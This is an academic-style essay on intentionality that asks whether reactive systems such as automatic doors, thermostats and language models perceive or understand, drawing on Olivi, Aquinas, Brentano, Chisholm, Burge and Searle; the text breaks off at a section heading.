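# Can a system without a perspective perceive or understand? Attention, reaction and the tests of intentionality

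## What the question asks

Intentionality is the property a mental state has when it is about something. A belief about Paris, a fear of dogs and the sight of a cup all have it. Philosophers have disagreed since the Middle Ages about what a creature needs for its sensory states to be about things. One long-standing answer is an act of attention or a point of view. On this view, a system that only reacts to what reaches it has neither, so it neither sees nor understands what is in front of it. Thirteenth-century friars debated a version of this view as a claim about the soul, and philosophers now debate whether it applies to thermostats, cameras and language models.

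Three ordinary cases show the difficulty. At a supermarket's automatic door, a beam of light shines across the doorway onto a photocell. When a shopper walks through the beam, the current in the cell drops and a motor slides the door open. In the second case, two people are in bed with the radio on, one asleep and the other awake. The same sounds reach both pairs of ears, but only the one who is awake hears the news. In the third, someone looks up from a kitchen table and sees a cup.

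In each case, something in the surroundings acts on something sensitive. Yet most people would say that the person in the kitchen perceives and that the door and the sleeper do not. Working sense organs cannot be the whole difference, because the sleeper has them. The difference cannot be responding correctly either, because the door reliably opens on time.

The person in the kitchen seems to have a cup in view, a round white thing over there that would still be there if nobody looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* describes experience of this kind as the presentation of a public, mind-independent subject-matter. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* similarly defines perceiving as sensing that presents its object as distinct from oneself. On that definition, plants sense without perceiving. This describes what the person seeing the cup has, but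 does not yet explain where it comes from.

Peter Olivi, a Franciscan who died in 1298, thought that perception requires attention. As Lička (2017) recounts in *Attention, Perceptual Content, and Mirrors*, Olivi held that sleepers perceive nothing because they are unconscious and so cannot attend to any object. He also gave the example of a waking person who misses something in plain view because their mind is on something else. The sleeper is the weaker example because someone asleep lacks both consciousness and attention, and we cannot tell which lack prevents perception. The distracted person is awake, so that case comes closer to isolating attention, and psychologists can reproduce it in a laboratory.

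### The terms

The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains, and it has no special tie to doing things on purpose. Intending to pick up a cup has intentionality, and so do seeing the cup, remembering it and hoping that there is coffee in it. Intentionality also differs from "intensionality" with an s, a logical feature of words and sentences. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals but differ in meaning, which logicians call a difference in intension. People confuse the two words partly because sentences about mental states are often intensional. For example, someone can believe that an animal has a heart without believing that it has a kidney.

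Whatever a state is directed at is its intentional object, and the object need not exist. A child can be afraid of a monster under the bed. (Franz Brentano, who revived the notion in 1874, held that all mental phenomena and no physical ones have this directedness.)

A state registers a stimulus when it varies reliably with it, as the current in a photocell varies with the light and a sleeper's eardrums vibrate with the sound of the radio. A state can do this without presenting an object as being some way. From here on, "perception" means a sensory state that presents things in the surroundings as being some way and that can be accurate or inaccurate. If what looks like a cup on the table is actually a flat painting of a cup, the viewer's visual state is inaccurate even though nothing is wrong with the viewer's eyes. Whether a perception must also be conscious is in dispute.

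The philosopher Tyler Burge is a leading recent defender of the distinction between registration and perception. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, he grants that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light up to human vision, but maintains that perception is a distinct kind of psychological state. On his account, a perception has two parts. One picks out a particular thing, and the other attributes a property, kind or relation to it, such as being white.

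"Representation" is the most ambiguous of these terms. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge reserves it for states that function to be about something and that are accurate or inaccurate. Burge's *Perception* (2014) separates this notion from looser ones of the same name, which are based on information, causation or function. An engineer who says that a voltage in the door's controller "represents" a clear beam is legitimately using one of these looser notions.

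A mental state may also have an object without being accurate or inaccurate about it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) describes two pains that feel exactly alike except that one is in the right hand and the other in the left, and treats this as a difference in what the pains are directed on. Burge denies that pains are in themselves accurate or inaccurate. Calling perception "directed" could therefore mean only that it has an object, or also that it can get the object wrong. The second requirement is stronger, and it is the one that the door has difficulty meeting.

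Understanding is grasping what something means or how its parts depend on one another. John Searle, the American philosopher best known for arguing that no computer program is enough for a mind, gives an example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but anyone who understands it would answer that he didn't. Searle allows that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English fully, in French less well, in German even less, and in Chinese not at all. He adds that there are still clear cases despite the borderline ones, and that his adding machine clearly understands nothing.

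### Three claims about a door

People talk as though doors had minds. One of Searle's examples is the remark that "the door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". He thinks we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to attribute our own intentionality to them, and that such talk proves nothing about doors. That seems right, but calling the remark a metaphor does not show at what point it stops being literally true. Splitting the remark into parts helps to find that point.

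"The door responds to people" is a claim about causes. It is true if people make the door open by crossing the beam, even though a dog, a trolley or a sheet of cardboard would also open it.

The claim that an automatic door represents people implies that some state of its mechanism is about people, and that this state is wrong when a piece of cardboard triggers it. But the cardboard does block the beam, the cell registers the change, and the motor runs as it should. The result is a mistake only because the installer wanted a door that opens for customers. So if the cell's state is about customers at all, its aboutness seems to come from the installer, as the meaning of the words in a book comes from writers and readers. Philosophers call this aboutness derived, and contrast it with original aboutness, which a state has without anyone's help.

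"The door sees people" makes a stronger claim still, because representing something doesn't always involve seeing it. The person in the kitchen may believe that there is a second cup in the cupboard without seeing it. Seeing requires a sensory state that presents the thing itself as being some way. Burge's test for such a state is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. The white cup sends much less light to the eye in a dark corner than by the window, yet it looks white in both places. The door has no comparable capacity, because its current only follows the light that falls on the cell. A child near the lamp and a trolley near the cell put the cell in the same state if they block the same amount of light.

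Someone who thinks the door sees could reply that the cell's state is accurate when something blocks the beam and inaccurate otherwise. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge grants that anyone can attach accuracy conditions to a thermostat or a plant in this way, but he considers them trivial because they add nothing to the explanation of what it does. The same is true of the door, because the current and the wiring explain its every movement. Burge takes the difference between trivial and explanatory conditions to mark a real break in nature, though a critic can fairly ask why explanatory usefulness should determine what exists. Even so, Burge is right to expect anyone who claims that the door sees to identify something it does that registration alone would not explain.

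### The argument in four steps

With the terms in hand, the old argument against reactive systems goes as follows.

1. To perceive is to be directed at an object.
2. Being directed at an object requires an act of attention or a perspective.
3. A purely reactive system has neither. (In such a system the current input alone fixes the output, through a set mapping, with no memory or model in between.)
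4. So a purely reactive system perceives nothing, and it understands nothing through perception.

The argument is valid, so the dispute has to be about its premises. The clause about understanding is narrow, since it leaves open the possibility that a system could understand something without ever having perceived anything.

Premise 1 depends heavily on what "directed" means, which is discussed in "Directedness on an object and the first tests for it". The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Olivi's case for its attention half is in "The argument that perceiving requires an act of attention", and the laboratory evidence is in "What experiments show about perceiving without attention". The perspective half is discussed in "What it is to have a perspective", since having a perspective can mean having a location, having a way of taking things, or there being something it is like to be the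 system. Premise 3 is tested in "Why a purely reactive system is said to see nothing". Taken strictly, it covers very few systems, because even a door that stays open for five seconds after the last shopper has gone through depends on something other than its current input.

Premise 2 may also leave out a source of aboutness, such as the causal links between a state and its object, or the job for which evolution or training shaped the state. "Whether a machine's meaning is its own or borrowed" and "Whether a state's history and function give it meaning" discuss that threat. "Looking for representation and understanding inside trained models" and "Whether vision models see what they describe" apply the conclusion to working machines.

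Premise 2 had opponents from the start. Medieval followers of Aristotle thought sensing was a way of being affected. Pasnau's *Theories of Cognition in the Later Middle Ages* describes Thomas Aquinas's account, in which a colour alters the air, the air alters the eye, and the sense at this stage contributes nothing of its own. *Sensation, Causality, and Attention* contrasts Olivi with another Franciscan, Roger Bacon. Bacon thought perception required a fully working sense organ to receive the likeness spreading out from the object, while Olivi thought it required attention to be focused on the object.

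Burge, a modern opponent of premise 2, can accept that the door sees nothing, but he rejects the reason the premise gives. He objects to the idea that perception comes about through something the individual does. He argues that the processes that turn a pattern of light on the retina into the sight of a cup are automatic and unconscious, and that nobody carries them out, although the resulting perception belongs to the whole animal. In his view, theories that demand more end up denying perception to infants and animals. For him, the door fails to see because it lacks constancies, whether or not it attends to anything. The two positions therefore disagree about a system that has constancies but performs no act of attention. Burge would count it as a perceiver, while a defender of premise 2 would have to find a perspective in it or else call it blind.

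### What perceiving is, and how anyone could tell

The topic involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The metaphysical question is what it is to perceive or understand. The evidential question is how an outside observer could tell that something perceives or understands. *Minds and Objects*, a paper on which animals have minds, puts the metaphysical question first, arguing that we can't settle whether any non-human animal has a mind without an account of what a mind is. In a related argument, Searle says the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves, since otherwise anyone could choose to count hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental.

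Searle's own thought experiment, the Chinese room, shows how different the two questions can be. He imagines himself answering written questions about stories in English, which he understands, and in Chinese, which he doesn't. He answers the Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching shapes with shapes, and becomes so good at it that his answers are as good as his English ones and pass for a native speaker's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding, and that the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's, is therefore inadequate.

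If Searle's Chinese room example works, it shows that understanding does not consist in giving the right answers. Right answers can still be evidence of understanding, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being the fever itself. In the example, Searle already knows which of the two languages he understands, an advantage that no outside observer has.

An account of what perceiving is may also fail to provide a reliable test for it. If perceiving requires there to be something it is like for the system, that answers the metaphysical question but leaves an observer with no obvious test. Burge's proposal is easier to test, because an experimenter can look for constancies by changing the lamp over a coloured object and checking whether an animal still treats it as the same colour. But an engineer could build a device that gives the same output under those two lamps using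 a short list of stored answers, and it would pass as long as nobody tried a third lamp.

The case of the sleeper raises the same difficulty, though no machine is involved. In the morning she has no idea what was on the news, which is what one would expect whether she heard nothing or heard some of it and forgot.

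## Directedness on an object and the first tests for it

The first premise of the old argument, that to perceive is to be directed at an object, takes its modern vocabulary from Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wanted to define the subject matter of psychology, and his main answer was intentionality. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, splits that answer into two claims, that everything mental is directed at an object and that nothing else is. The second claim matters more for machines, because if it is true, showing that a device has states directed at objects is enough to show that it has a mind.

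Brentano called directedness the "intentional inexistence" of an object. The "in" of "inexistence" means "inside", and his idea was that a mental act contains its object, as an act of hearing contains the sound heard. According to Wolfgang Huemer, critics soon complained that Brentano had turned the object into something mental. Someone who hears a real train has an inexistent object in Brentano's sense just as much as someone who dreams of one. Crane finds that well-known books by Daniel Dennett and Michael Tye misread the phrase as meaning that the object doesn't exist.

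In a later appendix, published in 1911 and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brentano discussed objects that don't exist. He pointed out that if one thing is larger than another, both have to exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He therefore doubted that thinking of a thing is a relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

His word "physical" is also misleading. McAlister explains in *Franz Brentano and Intentional Inexistence* that Brentano was dividing up human experience, which includes both mental and physical phenomena. When someone hears a sound, the hearing is a mental phenomenon and the sound is a physical one. So his claim that no physical phenomenon shows intentionality was about colours and sounds as they appear to people, not about devices such as thermostats. Later philosophers extended the claim to physical things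 in general. Crane prefers to say "non-mental", because if mental states turn out to be brain states, then some physical things are directed at objects.

### Pains and moods

Pains and moods are the usual counterexamples to the first claim. A pain in the ankle doesn't seem to be about anything, and Searle held that some anxiety isn't about anything either.

Crane replies that a pain presents a part of the body as hurting. To concentrate on an ache in your hand, you have to concentrate on your hand, which would be odd if the ache were only a quality in the mind. People with phantom limb pain feel as though their body extends further than it does, rather than feeling a pain in mid-air near where the limb used to be. This is good evidence for Crane's view, because the feeling presents a body part that isn't there.

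His reply about moods is less convincing. He is right that people can be anxious about something without being able to say what. He also rejects the easy answer that the object of a mood is its hidden cause, since a drug might cause you to hate someone without being the thing you hate. He suggests instead that an anxious person apprehends the world as a potentially disturbing place for them, and a depressed person apprehends it as pointless. But if "the world" can be the object of a state, it is hard to think of a state of mind without one. The argument about reactive systems needs only part of Brentano's first claim, that perceptions have objects, and hardly anyone who thinks moods lack objects denies that.

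### Chisholm's three tests

Brentano's talk of containing an object is hard to apply to anything but oneself. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), made it more precise by looking at the sentences people use to describe minds. Diogenes, for example, could have looked for an honest man even if there were none, but he couldn't have sat in his tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm gave three tests, and a sentence that passes any of them counts as intentional.

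1. *Existence.* A simple sentence passes if it uses a name or description in such a way that neither the sentence nor its contradictory implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything to which the expression applies.
2. *Embedded clause.* A sentence containing a propositional clause passes if neither the sentence nor its contradictory implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes.
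3. *Substitution.* Take a sentence that uses a name or description, and swap in another name or description of the same thing. The original passes if it doesn't imply the new sentence, even when we add that the two expressions stand for the same thing. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

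The tests apply to simple sentences, and a compound sentence counts as intentional if one of its parts does. Four examples give mixed results.

| Sentence | Existence | Embedded clause | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is looking for a unicorn | passes | has no clause | has no second name to swap in |
| Ann sees the morning star | fails | has no clause | fails |
| The thermostat registers 20 degrees | depends on "registers" | depends on "registers", once reworded | can pass |
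| It is possible that it rains | has no name | fails, but passes a looser version | has no name |

The unicorn sentence behaves as Brentano would want. Whether or not Ann is looking for a unicorn, nothing follows about whether there are any.

"Ann sees the morning star" clearly describes someone perceiving an object, but it passes none of the tests. If Ann sees the morning star, then the morning star exists. The morning star is also the evening star, so she sees the evening star too, even if she has never heard that they are the same planet. Chisholm knew that perception would not pass his first test, and he relied on the third, which works for sentences like "Ann sees that the morning star is rising". It doesn't follow that she sees that the evening star is rising. But that sentence reports what Ann takes to be the case, which plain seeing need not involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy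 mentions the option of denying that plain seeing is intentional at all. That would save the tests by giving up the first premise of the old argument.

Whether "the thermostat registers 20 degrees" passes the first two tests depends on what "registers" means. If a thermostat can register 20 degrees only when the air around it is at 20 degrees, the sentence fails the existence test, as sentences with "sees" do. If a thermostat next to a hot lamp can register 20 degrees in a cold room, the sentence passes. The same ambiguity affects the second test, for which we can reword the sentence as "the thermostat registers that the room is at 20 degrees." The sentence can pass the third test on either reading. Suppose the museum across town is also at 20 degrees today. It doesn't follow that the thermostat registers the museum's temperature, because the thermostat's state would stay the same if the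 museum got colder.

"It is possible that it rains" has nothing to do with anybody's mind. Chisholm's second test, strictly stated, excludes it because its contradictory, "it is not possible that it rains", implies that it doesn't rain. He excluded "he is able to visit India" for the same reason. But philosophers often state the test more loosely. In Crane's summary, a sentence passes if it embeds another sentence in a context that isn't truth-functional, meaning that the truth or falsity of the embedded sentence doesn't settle the truth or falsity of the whole. The sentence about rain passes this looser test. On a dry day, "it rains" and "two and two make five" are both false, yet it is possible that it rains and not possible that two and two make five.

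The difficulty remains under Chisholm's stricter wording, because similar sentences pass his third test as he wrote it. It is necessary that the tallest person in the room is at least as tall as everyone else there. Ann is the tallest person in the room. But it isn't necessary that Ann is at least as tall as everyone else there, since she might have been shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that substituting one term for another that refers to the same thing can also change whether sentences about causes and laws of nature are true. It concludes that passing such tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sentence to describe something that has intentionality.

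Chisholm had a partial defence, because he claimed only that we can always do without sentences that pass the tests when we describe anything other than minds. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" passes, but we can replace it with a sentence about which keys you press and what the machine then prints. He thought we couldn't do this for people. Suppose we try to define Jones's expecting to meet his aunt at the station as a bodily state that her arrival would satisfy and her absence would upset. If Jones met his aunt but took her for someone else, her arrival wouldn't satisfy that state. To repair the definition, we have to add that he takes her to be his aunt, and "takes" is the kind of word we were trying to remove.

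This is a better argument than the tests themselves, but it depends on the failure of the definitions Chisholm tried. He allowed that someone might yet succeed, and that the simple expectations of infants and animals might already be definable in terms of reinforcement and frustration. *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* also points out that under some of his definitions of intentionality, a sentence can be intentional while its negation is not. This undermines the claim that no intentional sentence about a mind is equivalent to one that isn't intentional.

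### Brittle glass

Other philosophers found the same features in plants and simple objects. A plant in a dark cupboard still has a tendency to turn towards light, even though there is none. Crane cites Berent Enç's *Intentional States of Mechanical Devices* (1982) as a good example of this general approach, which finds intentionality in things without minds.

Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argued that recent accounts of intentionality failed to distinguish it from the dispositions of lifeless objects. A disposition is a tendency a thing has even when it isn't showing it, as an unbroken glass is brittle. One of their examples is a substance that dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. We have to mention aqua regia to describe this tendency, yet the substance would have that tendency even if no aqua regia existed. They called this "a quick road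 to panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind, and took it to show that the accounts had left something out.

Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, found their examples contrived and instead compared two ordinary sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "the pane of glass is liable to break". Joe may never eat an apple and the glass may never break, but we can't describe either state without saying what it is a tendency towards. Joe needn't want an apple of a particular size, although any apple he eats will have one. Similarly, the glass isn't liable to break into a particular number of pieces, although if it breaks it will break into some number. Place concluded that Brentano had been describing dispositions in general, of which mental states are an especially rich and varied group.

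If Place is right, the second premise of the old argument is false, because the glass is directed at breaking but attends to nothing and has no point of view. A defender of the premise can reply that this kind of directedness is too undemanding to be what perceiving involves, since nobody thinks the glass perceives its future breaking. The defender then has to say what more is needed.

### What the glass lacks

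Crane finds two elements in what philosophers mean by intentionality. First, an intentional state seems to relate a thinker to an object, though this can't always be a real relation, because the object may not exist. Second, the state always presents its object under some aspect. On Crane's account, even a pain in the ankle has both elements. It presents the ankle as an ankle, not as the arrangement of tendons, bone and muscle that it is.

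The two elements explain why Chisholm's tests work as often as they do. We can't infer that unicorns exist from Ann's search because the search only seems to relate her to one. Substitution fails in reports of what Ann believes because she thinks of the planet under one aspect and may not recognise it under another. Crane therefore treats the tests as guides to how we describe intentionality rather than as a definition of it, so he can accept that sentences about causes and probabilities also pass them.

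The glass has at most the first element. Breaking doesn't present itself to the glass under any aspect, and Place himself reports that every attempt to construct a failure of substitution using brittle glass was unsuccessful. He drew a different conclusion, that substitution fails when we are in effect quoting someone. If Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man, it doesn't follow that Joe is pleased that the bishop has returned, because Joe might not put it that way. But if Joe is a dog, it does follow, because a dog has no words for us to misreport.

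The dog in this example presumably recognises Victor by his smell or his step, and might ignore him in a wetsuit. So Victor appears to the dog in a particular way, which the substitution test misses because our sentences about the dog don't record it.

Crane says that asking whether a creature has intentionality goes together with asking what its mental life is like for it. He admits that this would be circular if we didn't already grasp what a mind is, but he thinks we do, and that we express this by saying that a mind has a perspective on the world. Someone who believes that a machine has intentional states but no experience could fairly object that this comes close to deciding the matter in advance, although Crane allows for primitive forms of intentionality that are only remotely connected with conscious life.

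### Sentences about machines

People already describe machines in sentences that pass Chisholm's tests. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by Bennett, gives an example of the intentional description that Dennett allows. A thermostat closes its switch because it thinks that this is the way to raise the temperature. This sentence passes the second test, since a thermostat could think so and be wrong. But the tests concern only what a sentence implies, not whether it is true, so a false sentence such as "the teapot believes there are tigers in India" also passes. Someone can therefore agree that "the model believes there are tigers in India" passes every relevant test and still deny that a language model believes anything.

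Machines that produce language complicate matters further. A program that prints "Tully denounced Catiline" has not necessarily printed "Cicero denounced Catiline", although Tully and Cicero are the same man. On Place's account, this is just how quotation works, and it would be equally true of a photocopier.

The tests are more useful for finding out what someone means by a claim about a machine. If an engineer says that a camera system "detects" a pedestrian, we can ask whether that implies that a pedestrian is there. If it does, the system can't detect a pedestrian wrongly, so the word describes a success but not yet a state that could be mistaken. If it doesn't, the engineer still has to explain what makes the state about pedestrians when the system is responding to a lamp post.

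We can also apply the substitution test to the machine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a galvanometer, whose needle shows the flow of an electric current. Because a law connects current with a difference in voltage, the needle cannot carry information about one without the other. But a person can know that a current is flowing without knowing that there is a voltage difference. To find out whether a machine is more like the needle or the person, we would have to present it with the same thing in two ways and see whether it ever treats them differently.

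## The argument that perceiving requires an act of attention

If Place is right, a pane of glass is directed at breaking without attending to anything. A defender of the old argument's second premise has to say what perceiving involves beyond being directed at something, and one answer is an act of attention. Peter Olivi made a long and detailed case for this answer, against the account of the senses that many of his contemporaries took from Aristotle.

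On the Aristotelian account, a likeness of the object's colour, called a *species* in Latin, reaches the eye through the air. Pasnau (1997), in *Theories of cognition in the later Middle Ages*, shows that Thomas Aquinas thought the senses were so passive that objects are enough by themselves to bring about sensing. In one place Aquinas says that for a sense to be affected is for it to sense. He thought the intellect, unlike the outer senses, had to do some work of its own on what it received.

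But air receives the likeness too, so if receiving an apple's colour were all there is to seeing it, the air between the apple and the eye would also see it. Aquinas considered the parallel case of smell and answered that air doesn't perceive smells because it has no sensory power. That is true, but it doesn't explain what a sensory power adds to receiving the likeness.

### Augustine's reversal

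Augustine, who died in 430, described sensing as something the soul does. He ranked the soul above the body and thought that the lower could not act on the higher, so a sound can affect the ear but not the soul. According to Silva, in *Intentionality in Medieval Augustinianism*, Augustine thought that the soul responds to the change in the ear by acting there with more attention, and that we sense when the soul notices this activity.

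Silva stresses that the soul attends to the body before the sound begins. Augustine wrote that the soul was giving life to the ears even during the silence. He also observed that people who have lost their sight still try to see, and concluded that their attention had survived the loss of the organ.

Olivi agreed with Augustine that the soul is active, but he argued that it attends to the external object, such as a bell, rather than to the change the object causes in the body, as Augustine thought. A soul that attends to a change in its own ear, he argued, senses that change and not the bell that caused it.

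### Olivi's case

We can set out Olivi's main argument like this.

1. A sleeper's ears receive the same impressions as the ears of someone awake, and the eyes of a person deep in thought receive impressions from whatever is in front of them.
2. The sleeper doesn't hear those sounds, and the person deep in thought doesn't see those things.
3. So receiving an impression is not enough for perceiving.
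4. What both of them lack is that the sense has not turned toward the object.
5. So no sense perceives an object until it has turned toward it.

Olivi thought perceiving would require an act of attention even if the Aristotelians were right that the eye takes in likenesses of things. However many it took in, the eye would still have to turn to the thing itself. He complained that people believed Aristotle on this subject without reason, treating him as the god of the age.

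The argument is persuasive as far as step 3, provided that the person deep in thought really fails to see. Step 4 is harder to defend, because attention isn't the only thing that could be missing. Peter Auriol, a younger Franciscan, used the same example of the distracted person and also denied that receiving is enough, since otherwise the air would perceive. But as Lička explains, Auriol thought the missing element was a response by which the sense makes the thing appear to someone. Lička distinguishes four things medieval writers could mean by calling the senses active: that they send something out, attend, cause their own acts, or process what they receive. Olivi's two examples show that some activity is missing, but not that it is attention rather than processing.

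Olivi also had an argument that doesn't depend on the examples. Perceiving is an act of a living thing, and he held that whatever directly causes such an act must be alive. A stone isn't alive, and neither is its likeness in the eye, so the cause must be a power of the soul. This argument would rule out perception in machines, but only for someone who already accepts that nothing lifeless can produce a perception.

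Olivi also appealed to experience. Perceiving sometimes feels like something we do, reaching out to the object, and sometimes like something the object presses into us. He thought the Aristotelians had considered only the second feeling. Both feelings are familiar, but neither is good evidence of whether the mind or the object causes the perception.

### How attention reaches its object

Olivi's usual word for the turning of a sense toward its object is *aspectus*, which means roughly "look" or "regard". He compared a sense to iron, which can be a shapeless lump or be drawn out to a sharp point like a sword. A sense can likewise be wrapped up in itself or keenly intent on something. A person can direct attention to what is in view, to a memory or to something imagined, and can also be alert without focusing on anything in particular.

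But how does attention reach the bell? Olivi rejected an older theory that the eye sends out rays of very fine matter, partly because wind and hot air would then disturb our sight, and they don't. He still described attention as travelling in straight lines and bouncing off mirrors at equal angles, like the rays, and called it a "virtual" ray or extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter John Olivi* takes "virtual" here to mean the opposite of "real". Nothing leaves the eye, and the act of seeing takes place in the soul. Olivi commented that people are speaking metaphorically when they say that the mind is wherever it fixes its attention.

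The object is where attention stops, so Olivi called it a "terminative" cause. The sense produces the act of seeing, while the object makes it an act of seeing this cup rather than that one. He compared looking to shooting an arrow at a mark. A large object is easier to see for the same reason that a large target is easier to hit, not because it acts more strongly on the eye.

Duns Scotus, another Franciscan, complained that anyone with Olivi's view has to add a fifth kind of cause to Aristotle's four. The arrow comparison also doesn't explain how the viewer finds out that the cup is white, because an arrow brings nothing back to the archer. Pasnau makes this objection to several of Olivi's comparisons, including one with light that takes on the shape of the object it falls on. The shape is still where the object is, not where the viewer is.

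Illusions raise a further problem. If someone whirls a burning torch in the dark, onlookers seem to see a ring of fire, but there is no ring at which their attention could stop. Olivi replied that they see the flame at one point after another and that memory supplies the ring. Pressing on one eye with a finger makes a single candle look like two. Olivi said that each eye has its own attention and that the pressure misdirects one of them. His reply about the torch places the mistake in memory rather than in seeing. His reply about the candle allows seeing itself to go wrong, but a misdirected line of attention doesn't obviously explain why a second candle appears where there isn't one. If perceptions can be inaccurate, something other than the object has to contribute to what they present.

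### Turning to what one has not yet seen

Olivi's conclusion also seems to involve a regress. To turn toward the cup, I have to aim at it, which apparently requires knowing that it is there. If I can only learn that by seeing the cup, and can only see it after turning toward it, I can never do either.

Olivi answers that attention is directed outward before it has found an object. On Lička's reading, attention scans the surroundings and passes through air and water until an opaque object stops it. It then settles on that object, and the sense produces an act of seeing it. I don't have to choose the cup in advance, only to be awake with my eyes open. Silva finds a similar two-stage view in Olivi, in which a general directedness toward the world comes first and an object then makes it definite, and traces this view back to Augustine.

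This stops the regress, but it weakens the thesis. A general alertness now comes before seeing the cup, and alertness is more like a condition than an act. The focus on the cup comes only after the cup has stopped the scan. Olivi also says that attention always needs an object. Perhaps the object of general attention is the surroundings as a whole, but he would then have to explain how someone can attend to the surroundings without already perceiving some of them.

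### A flash of lightning

Nobody turns toward a flash of lightning before it comes, so the flash seems to seize our attention. Aquinas could accept this, and he wrote that a violent enough sound can draw the hearing of someone absorbed in looking at something. Olivi couldn't explain the flash this way, because he held that no body can act on the soul.

Olivi explained the case by what he called the "way of connection", in Latin *via colligantiae*. Body and soul belong to one living being, so a change in one can bring about a change in the other. The flash changes the eye, and through the connection this affects the soul's power of sight. This draws the person's attention to the flash, and they see it only once they attend to it. Pasnau points out an odd consequence of Olivi's theory. The light entering the eye contributes no more to seeing the flash than seeing the flash contributes to hearing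 the thunder, because in each case the earlier event only gets our attention.

This seems to amount to the body acting on the soul. Some of Olivi's contemporaries held that an object excites the soul, and that the soul itself then produces the perception. Henry of Ghent, for example, said that the likeness in the sense organ excites the power of sense and inclines it to its act. Olivi objected that if an object can rouse the soul, it still acts on the soul. In his own theory the flash rouses the soul indirectly, but it still starts the process.

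Loud noises that wake people up are even harder for Olivi to explain. He said a noise couldn't wake someone whose senses weren't already somewhat attentive. But if sleepers are slightly attentive, they are a less clear example of people who hear nothing because they lack attention. Pasnau also notes that Olivi here speaks of sensing the impression the sound makes, which is what Olivi criticised Augustine for.

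A modern defender could say that the impression in the ear only has to trigger a shift of attention, as smoke triggers an alarm, without presenting anything to the sleeper. That would be registration without perception, and it seems a good answer for a sudden bang. It is less convincing for a parent who sleeps through a passing lorry but wakes when the baby whimpers. The whimper is quieter, so loudness can't explain the waking. Something must tell the two sounds apart before the parent attends to either. The defender has to argue that this sorting is still only registration, however elaborate it becomes.

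### Does attention make perception or select from it?

Aquinas could have accepted Olivi's examples. He describes someone listening so hard that they don't perceive a person walking past, and he says that every power of knowing requires attention. That requirement looks inconsistent with his claim that objects alone are enough to cause sensing.

Pasnau considers two ways of making Aquinas consistent. On the first, the senses receive sounds passively, but hearing them requires a further judgement, and only that judgement needs attention. Pasnau rejects this because Aquinas counts the passive stage as seeing colours in the ordinary sense. The second relies on Aquinas's distinction between whether a power acts at all and what in particular it does. The perceiver can influence whether sight acts, for instance by deciding to look to the left. The object then determines whether the perceiver sees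 white or black. On this reading, the senses must be attentive before they can receive properly, much as they must be undamaged.

William of Ockham went further than Aquinas and argued that even the intellect is passive. Everyone agreed that we can think harder about one thing than another, but Ockham attributed this to the will. He thought the intellect itself was no more active than a stone warmed by the sun. Scotus took a middle position. He held that the intellect and a likeness of the object produce a thought together, and that neither could do so alone. He compared them to two parents, each of whom contributes a power that doesn't come from the other.

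Aquinas's position shows how little follows from the claim that perception requires attention. Seeing also requires open eyelids, but they don't explain why seeing a cup is about the cup. The old argument explains directedness only if attention makes a sensory state about its object, rather than just being a condition for perception. The examples of the sleeper and the distracted person can't establish this, because both people would still fail to see or hear if attention only turned perception on and off.

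Aquinas remarked that for a sense to be affected is for it to sense. Someone who took this literally could go further than he did and reject Olivi's description of the distracted person. On this view, a man deep in thought who passes a friend in the street does see the friend, and attention only selects which of his perceptions he notices, remembers or acts on. Olivi would say the man had no perception of the friend at all. The man's own report can't settle the disagreement, because on either view he will sincerely say later that he saw nobody. Psychologists call such failures inattentional blindness, and they have ways of looking for traces of what people say they missed.

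### The attention of the sun

Olivi extended virtual attention beyond souls. In discussing how causes act at a distance, he set out the view that the sun does so by being virtually turned toward everything its power can reach. On this view, every natural cause has a virtual attention that extends as far as its effects do. Olivi did not endorse this view outright, but he gave many arguments for it and rebutted none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as his own position.

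If so, virtual attention doesn't separate perceivers from everything else. The sun is virtually turned toward a stone when it shines on it, but it doesn't see the stone. The lamp at the supermarket door would qualify too. Olivi describes the eye's attention as travelling in a straight line until something stops it, and as reflecting off a mirror at an equal angle. The lamp's light would do the same when it met a shopper or a mirror.

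He could answer that the sun's power produces only light and heat, whereas the soul's power produces an act of apprehending something. But that is a difference in what the powers produce, and both cases still involve virtual attention. So a defender needs to identify a kind of attention that only perceivers have. The encyclopedia describes the soul's attention as "intentional", and Olivi himself defined attention as a "virtual or intentional turning" of a power toward its object. But the second premise was supposed to explain what directedness on an object requires. If it requires attention that is already directed on objects in the way minds are, the premise is true but explains nothing.

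### Three modern accounts

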